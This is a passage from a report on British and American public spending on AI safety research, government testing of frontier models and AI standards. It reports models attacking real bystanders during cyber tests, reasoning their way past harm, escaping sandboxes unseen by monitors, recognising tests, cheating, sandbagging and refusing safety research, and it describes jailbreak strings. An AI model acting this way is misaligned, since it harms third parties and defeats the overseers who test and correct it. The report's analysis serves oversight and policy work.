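In February the government said that a second round would open in the summer, but that round seems to have lapsed. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

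AISI's smaller grant schemes have less to do with control. The UK government announced AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project for work on threats such as misuse of AI and failures in critical systems. *UK AISI awards 20 systemic AI safety grants* (Cummings, 2026) describes another programme, which gave seed grants totalling about £4 million to researchers studying what happens when hospitals, energy grids and financial markets all come to depend on AI. This research could help explain passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising AI, but it will not show developers how to align a model.

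The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, gives each programme to a single director with wide freedom to decide what to back. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme aims to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. Engineers write a mathematical model of the system they want to manage, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must never happen to it. The AI must then prove that its plan keeps the chance of that outcome below a set limit, and a much simpler program checks the proof before anyone acts on the plan.

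The great attraction of this scheme is that nobody would have to trust the AI itself. But the proof is only as reliable as the model of the world it is based on. Specifying what must not happen to a power grid is far easier than specifying what an agent with internet access must not do to society. The approach therefore suits narrow, well-understood tasks better than the general-purpose agents that caused the trouble in 2026.

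### What Britain spends, and on what

AISI had £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year. The 2025 Spending Review then gave it £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spread that over the four years to 2029/30, at £60 million a year, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT (2025)). Under that plan, AISI would have had 9 per cent less each year than in 2025/26, before inflation, while the models it studies were improving rapidly. The government split up the department in 2026, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

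The October 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million, which would raise its income from £60 million to £100 million a year if the money covers the three financial years from 2027/28. A month later, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said the Budget put "another £500 million" behind AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review, but it did not break down either sum.

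The Budget announcements are more specific. Most of the amounts below come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The information on the agentic security unit and the money for public services comes from Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

| Budget item | £ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing, research and technical standards |
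| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Detecting rogue AI agents and responding to incidents |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Cyber defence using AI agents |
| Public-service cyber security | 24 | Hospitals, schools and local authorities |

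These items add up to £479 million, which is close enough to £500 million to suggest they are mostly the same money, although the prime minister's office did not mention biology. If they are, cyber defence takes £154 million, about a third, and biosecurity takes slightly more. The remaining £160 million goes to the two bodies that deal with AI systems escaping control. One is an incident unit. The other is AISI, whose £120 million also has to pay for testing models for misuse and developing standards. Research on alignment and control will therefore probably receive well under a quarter of the £500 million.

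The cyber funding would limit the damage an escaped agent could do, but it wouldn't make an escape less likely. AISI's research budget is also small compared with what the state spends on making AI more useful. UKRI, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, while AISI originally had £240 million for the same period.

### American programmes

US spending is harder to add up because it passes through several agencies and is seldom labelled as safety funding. In its spending law for 2024, Congress let NIST use up to $10 million to set up the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. The UK's AISI had £66 million the following year, nearly nine times as much at an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound.

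The National Science Foundation, which funds most American academic computer science, ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The programme's first grants, in October 2023, totalled $10.9 million. The foundation also gave $9 million to a Northeastern University project that lets academics use shared computers to examine the inner workings of large open models, because few universities could afford to run such models alone.

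DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has worked on related problems for longer. Between 2017 and 2021 it funded methods for explaining an AI system's decisions, and it then backed defences against inputs designed to fool AI. In 2024 it started a programme called AI Quantified to find mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. DARPA mainly wants to know whether a soldier can rely on a system in combat, which only partly overlaps with the question of whether a system will resist correction.

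In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration recommended bringing these efforts together in a programme led by DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would study interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model), control and resistance to hostile inputs. The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It also recommended a hackathon at which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses, but set no budget for the programme or the hackathon. Although the administration opposes most regulation of AI, it accepted that control is an unsolved technical problem on which the state should work.

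### Beside the companies' budgets

Public spending on safety is far smaller than what the companies spend on AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, before the large expansion of the following two years. AISI's whole budget for 2025/26 is less than 2 per cent of that. In February 2026 Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, told investors to expect capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, which would match AISI's budget in a little over four hours. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the money buys data centres that also serve search and cloud customers.

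The most useful comparison would be with the companies' own spending on safety, but they do not publish comparable figures. Much of the work is also hard to classify. For example, a team that stops a model from inventing facts is improving the product and arguably also aligning the model.

### How much should a society spend?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to work out the right amount from first principles. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a "statistical life" when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price at which anyone would sell their life. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they have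 paid $10 million to save, on average, one life.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than American output per person in a year, which is about $85,000, but it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger will arrive once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the cost, and Jones suggests that 5 to 10 per cent of income a year might be appropriate.

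That would be the price of removing the entire risk with certainty, which no programme can offer, so Jones brings in the effectiveness of spending. Let *s* be the share of national income that goes on reducing the risk. At the best level of spending,

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *δ* is the risk, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so *V* is roughly 180. Jones takes a risk of 1 per cent and supposes that *η* is at least 0.01. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, or about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

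Jones's fuller model replaces *η* with two other guesses, that spending can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk and that devoting a whole year's GDP to the problem would remove half of that removable risk. The optimum is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is half as large. The investment writer Klement reports two more of the model's results in *Preventing the terminator scenario*. The optimum is 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 per cent if people also value future generations. Jones finds that spending nothing can be optimal when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. But in most of the cases he tries, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified, and the published chapter keeps that conclusion (Jones).

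The large percentages are inconsistent with Jones's own valuation of the risk. Spending 15.8 per cent of annual output per person, which is $85,000, every year for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. He values removing the entire 1 per cent risk at $100,000, and removing the half that spending can reach at $50,000. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in his March 2025 version, which measures spending over a ten-year period but the value of life in single years. With both in the same units, his baseline assumptions imply spending nothing. Spending a full year of American output would cost $85,000 per person and cut each person's risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000.

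The same correction applies to the shorter formula if the spending lasts ten years. The corrected answer is still large, and it depends almost entirely on *η*.

| If 1% more spending cuts the risk by | Share of GDP in Jones's formula | Share each year if spending lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.18% | 0.018% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 1.8% |

Even 0.18 per cent of American GDP is about $50 billion a year, hundreds of times AISI's budget. Jones counts anything that lowers the risk, including better security or slower deployment, so the figure is not a target for research grants. The few thousand people who know how to do alignment research could not sensibly spend that much.

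His starting point is better used to work out what a given programme would have to achieve. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a programme costing $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 3.4 million. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so AISI's £66 million is worthwhile if it lowers the same chance for 69 million Britons by about 1 in 2 million. Nobody can measure whether it does. But anyone who thinks the danger is as high as 1 per cent, and that research has some chance of finding a remedy, should expect it to achieve such a small reduction.

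This argument does not depend on special concern for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which focuses on people now alive, already supports spending much more to guard against catastrophes. A sceptic could put the danger at one in a billion, and the calculation would then no longer support the spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Such surveys show that the worry is common in the field, but they are weak evidence about the true probability. The calculation also assumes that research lowers the risk, which some people doubt.

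### Doubts about paying for research

Safety research has made AI more capable before. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on human preferences, in which people choose the better of two outputs and a second model learns to predict their choices. They wanted to give AI goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later applied the method to its language models, and its testers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI also used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which helped start the current AI race.

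The objection has a real case behind it, and it applies most strongly to work that makes models better at doing what users want. Work on detecting deception or containing an untrusted agent gives a developer less to sell, although good containment might encourage a company to use a dangerous model sooner. A funder can also exclude projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its general performance, as the National Science Foundation did in its safety programme. Public grants are too small to add much to the companies' own work on capabilities, so the danger is that a grant will occasionally produce a powerful idea, which may cost very little to develop.

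Companies will probably fund too little safety research because safety knowledge is a public good, although other critics say that companies would pay for this research themselves. Companies do pay for some, and they have obvious reasons to want models that obey instructions. But in July 2023, for example, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share.

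Companies also tend to study their own methods. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". That is a good reason for a public fund, but it also makes it a little uncomfortable that OpenAI and Anthropic help to pay for research that might show their approach to be unsafe. The advisory board includes Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind scientist, and Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. AISI runs the programme, and there is no sign that the companies have steered the grants. A government could remove the doubt by paying the whole £27 million itself, which is less than a quarter of AISI's new Budget money.

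The UK government cannot match AI companies' pay. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, while American developers offer several times that, often with shares. AISI has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, including some senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evidently some researchers will accept less money to do public work or to get early access to every leading company's models. Computing power is a harder constraint than pay. AISI has priority access to public machines worth more than £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other British researchers.

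Funding alone also does not secure access to unreleased models, because the companies that own them decide who may study them and how closely. The state already depends on these companies for the new biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This is more than the Budget gave AISI. Theoretical work, such as the research on debate, needs little access to the companies' models, which is one reason a public funder might favour it. Experiments on the most capable models will depend on the companies' goodwill unless a law gives outsiders a right of access.

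The last difficulty is that developers can ignore the results. There is little evidence that they have taken up publicly funded safety research. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, with support from the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the US Army, built an automatic method for finding strings of apparent gibberish that made chatbots answer harmful requests. Strings found using small open models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and the companies blocked those particular strings, but the underlying weakness remained. Developers often respond to research that exposes a fault with a quick patch like this.

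AISI's influence is harder to trace when its researchers propose a method than when they report a fault. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak of AISI and Mikita Balesni of the testing organisation Apollo Research led a paper urging developers to keep their models' written reasoning legible, so that monitors can spot bad intentions in it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it, and that December OpenAI published its own tests of how well monitors can read such reasoning. But OpenAI was already working on the idea before the paper appeared, so AISI may have helped to spread a practice that the company would have adopted anyway. AISI has had its clearest effects on developers by testing their models and reporting what it finds.

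The Alignment Project's 60 teams have had less than ten months to work. AISI took about seven months after the launch to make the first awards, and academic research commonly takes a year or two to produce a result. That pace is reasonable for most sciences but slow for a field in which developers replace their models every few months.

Even if one of the teams finds a reliable way to align models, developers would still have to use it. They would adopt a free improvement on their own, as they did with training on human preferences, but they might not adopt a method that made models slower or more expensive to run. A research grant doesn't give the government the power to make every developer adopt it.

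## Government testing of frontier models

Governments learn most about frontier models by testing them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The UK's AISI has evaluated the leading companies' models since November 2023, but no British law requires companies to take part or to act on the results.

### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI chose to give AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before releasing it to the public in 2026. Anthropic had signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025, and OpenAI signed one that July, but neither is legally binding. AISI describes its work with both companies as voluntary. It added a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

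The testers ran GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers, the safeguards that detect and block hacking, switched off. This shows what the model attempts when nothing blocks it. In other cases the AI Security Institute receives a snapshot, a copy of a model that the developer is still working on, as it did with Claude Opus 4.5. If training continues after the snapshot, the tested model is not quite the same as the one customers will use.

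Testers also need information that customers don't get. Frontier models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies often show the public only a summary. For the study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's staff could read the full reasoning of every model. The developer also decides how long testers have. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, after previously allowing months. A few days may be enough to run an existing set of tasks, but not to design a new test for an unforeseen danger.

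AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would repeat what happened that summer, when agents working on hacking exercises attacked real outsiders. It gave the model an exercise and used another AI to simulate the whole setting, so that no real person could be harmed. AISI published the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

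AISI publishes some of its results and works closely with Britain's cyber and defence agencies. Very few people see the most sensitive records. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions without the sensitive details. AISI also arranged for METR to review the case independently.

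OpenAI had no obligation to act on AISI's GPT-6 Astra result, and it released the model. It strengthened its protections, but OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes this to the company's own finding that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. It is therefore hard to tell how much AISI's test influenced the decision.

The influence of government testing is clearer when testers find a specific fault. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day of the report. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Developers can repair faults like these in days, but nobody knows how to remove a model's tendency to attack bystanders that quickly.

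### The British and American institutes

AISI and CAISI were close partners at first. Both governments announced their institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit. In April 2024 the institutes agreed to share access to models and test them together, and before the end of that year they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. Work on loss of control continued. That June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept voluntary testing and also told the centre to assess foreign models and oppose foreign regulation of American technology.

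| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute |
| Emphasis since 2025 | National security, crime, loss of control | National security, foreign models, American competitiveness |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very small, with no permanent leader in November 2026 |
| Company agreements | Include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 |
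| Published output | Frequent, including results that embarrass developers | Stopped publishing its research |

The information on CAISI's leadership and publishing comes from an Associated Press investigation, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the story, adds that CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office. That could get a warning to the president faster, but it also means that when CAISI is silent, nobody outside can tell whether it found nothing or was told not to speak. AISI is part of a government too, and ministers presented its main report of 2025 as a source of data. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the report is not intended to make policy recommendations. But AISI does publish, so other researchers can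 check at least some of its work.

The two bodies still cooperate. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking.

### What the tests have found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Its coverage of loss of control concentrates on self-replication, because a model that could copy itself onto other computers would be very hard to shut down. AISI broke this into simplified tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks needed to open an account. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 such tasks. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 per cent. They did worst at the later stages, which involve getting a copy running and keeping it running, and AISI thought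 they were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

AISI also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Models could do this when told to, but AISI had not detected one doing it unprompted. Its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task than on small models.

At that time models struggled with AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. In one range with nine stages, they seldom completed the second or third. A year later, AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and in which AISI had planted no weaknesses (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according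 to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also gives good reasons for caution: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A criminal using the public version would have a harder time. This is less reassuring about an escaped agent, because developers use much the same kinds of network defence to contain their own models.

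While Zero Energy measured ability, the October investigation of Mythos 5 examined what the model was inclined to do. In the original July test, AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model's reasoning described the person it was attacking as part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether this mistaken belief had caused the attack.

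The researchers took the summary of its work that Mythos 5 had written just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another AI simulating the consequences, or asked it directly about the target. When asked, with about four pieces of evidence added, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when left to continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces added. After the researchers inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

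So the mistaken belief does not explain the behaviour very well. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", finding bad reasons to do what the task seemed to require. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would cause harm. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a model's values by asking it questions. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which models attacked, depending on the model.

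If developers can't rely on a model's good intentions, they need AI monitors to watch what it does. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a study based partly on 25 expert interviews, examines how this kind of oversight might weaken. By December AISI had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

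A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning cannot check work done this way. AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

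The 45 per cent figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of the total, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16 per cent of all runs. The model was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Monitoring still works, but developers have less margin for error than they had a year ago.

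### Models that recognise a test

Many of these results depend on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. In April 2026 AISI published tests in which models acted as research assistants at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four models, though some often refused to do the research. AISI also reported that every model it tested in this way could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked to. The same month an agent in one of AISI's sandboxes worked out the institute's name and identified a member of its staff.

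Models' awareness of being tested has since grown. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. Whether a model acts on that possibility matters more than whether it considers it. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for not estimating whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

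*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. When an added sentence told Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered a single task and peralice calls the results tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would badly distort a safety test.

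In the Mythos 5 investigation, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but AISI's researchers think one reason may be that it more often suspected an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over how much of the improvement in newer models comes from better training. The researchers dropped GPT-6 Astra from part of the study because it recognised the simulation so often that they could not trust the results.

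If a model attacked bystanders in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognised a test, and it recognised 96 per cent of tests, AISI could expect to see an attack in only 0.4 per cent of its runs. It would have a 67 per cent chance of seeing none in 100 runs. Even a model that never recognised tests would pass a 100-run test 99 times out of 100 if it misbehaved once in 10,000 tasks, and it would then misbehave about 100 times in its first million tasks for customers.

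A bad test result is much more informative than a good one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about real people. A government can therefore use test results to justify stopping a release, but they are poor grounds for declaring a model safe.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings, because a model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Methods that use this "white-box" access are still immature, and they would require developers to share some of their most closely guarded property.

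Cheating during tests can make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cheating by five models in 475 runs each. Scenarica's *the purchasable half* gives rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, and AISI warns that its figures are lower bounds. Limits on computing power can make a model look less capable, because agents often solve harder tasks when testers let them work for longer.

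### What testers don't see

Most government tests focus on the period before public release, when a company may already have been using the model internally for weeks. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before deploying Mythos Preview widely among its own staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, during internal use. OpenAI now requires GPT-6 Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff use them, but the company designs and grades that evaluation itself. AISI has begun to address this gap, and by July 2026 it was trying to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use on their own agents, with the companies' agreement.

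More realistic tests of dangerous models are also riskier. AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests and did not resume most of its work until around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it first tightened internet access and added live monitoring. Private testers have made mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models reached real systems through a fault in an outside company's test environment.

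A company can also decline to take part, or take part late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave AISI access only afterwards, according to Time magazine. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Models with openly published weights are easier to test because AISI can download them without asking, but by then anyone else can download them too, and nobody can recall the copies.

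American policy might restrict access further. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, and on 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework concentrates on hacking ability, which the government tests with a classified benchmark. The White House did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

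Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This is a serious matter for Britain because almost every frontier model AISI tests is American. AISI has published pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2 since August, so the framework has evidently not stopped all sharing. The text may permit it, officials may have chosen to allow it, or the companies may have agreed to it earlier. Until the White House publishes the framework, AISI cannot show that it would keep its access if US officials changed their minds.

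### Would compulsion make companies less candid?

Defenders of the voluntary system say that a law would give governments more access but make developers less honest with them. AISI cannot fine anyone, so an engineer can mention a strange result to its testers without triggering an investigation. If the law required disclosure, lawyers would decide what to hand over, and they would probably provide only what the statute demanded. Good testing needs help that is hard to specify in a statute, such as an informal warning that the next model behaves oddly.

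The aftermath of the Mythos 5 incident supports this argument. Anthropic exchanged findings with AISI throughout the investigation and published its own analysis, in which it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A company seems unlikely to write that about its own product if it expects a regulator to fine it.

However, Anthropic was responding to an incident that AISI had already made public. The company refused when Liam Byrne asked for METR's full, unpublished report on it. A voluntary system also gets the least cooperation from companies with the most to hide. Testers who rely on companies for access to future models have a reason to soften their criticism of current ones, although AISI's published criticism of both OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that it has not done this so far.

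Aviation combines mandatory testing with confidential reporting. Aircraft makers cannot sell an airliner until it has passed safety tests. American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a confidential scheme run by NASA since 1976, and they generally escape a penalty for honest errors. A law on AI could likewise guarantee testers access to every frontier model and protect developers' staff who speak frankly to them.

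The value of such a law would depend on who did the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI outputs on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence. That applies to government testers as well as companies. If developers had to submit models to a centre that published nothing, the public might learn less than it does now from AISI's voluntary tests. Legislators would also have to decide what counts as an adequate test. Neither institute has a settled answer, now that models recognise so many of the current tests.

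## Setting standards for how AI is developed

A standard is a written specification of how to do or measure something that many organisations can follow. Trade associations, government agencies such as NIST and international bodies such as ISO write them. Some standards specify a result, such as how much current a cable must carry without overheating. Others specify only a way of working. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Anthropic was certified under it in January 2025, which is evidence that the company has orderly procedures but not that its models will stay under control.

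Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. English law, for example, requires private landlords to keep their wiring up to British Standard 7671. In the US, according to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. If federal buyers required certain evaluation results, developers would have to achieve them to win contracts.

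A court may also treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but it does not have to accept an industry's usual practice as good enough. In 1932 an American appeal court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

A standard for keeping AI under control would have to specify which models it covers, what developers must measure, how much risk is tolerable and how much evidence is enough.

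### Which models to cover

The usual threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a model as a frontier model only above 10²⁶, ten times as many.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations used to train a model is to multiply its number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

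A developer knows this number before training starts, so a rule based on it can apply early and is easy to check. But computing power is an increasingly poor guide to ability. By the same rule of thumb, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total and well under the European threshold, yet it beat Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take an eighth as many two years later. The count also doesn't reflect how much better a model can perform by working longer on each task after training.

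Revenue is even easier to check, and a revenue threshold spares small firms. California applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a revenue threshold can miss a company that builds a dangerous model before it sells anything. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product.

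A threshold based on measured ability reflects the danger most closely. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said that in its first year it chose which systems to test partly on this basis, concentrating on those likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it, and a model that underperforms on purpose could escape them. A sensible standard would probably use computing power to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which need stronger safeguards, and would let a regulator lower the computing threshold as training becomes more efficient.

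### What to measure

Testers can already measure some of the abilities a model would need to escape human control. The AI Security Institute reported that by 2025 the best models completed more than 40 per cent of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5 per cent in late 2023. Such figures are useful for regulation only if different testers obtain them in the same way. When NIST asked for comments on CAISI's draft guidance, it acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

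That draft became the basis for the first joint guidance from a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed in July 2026. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, how to draw out a model's best performance and what records to keep, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In August, NIST released a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations, as reported in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about "uplift", roughly the extra ability that people gain from using AI. These documents should make test results easier to compare, but they don't set limits for developers to stay within.

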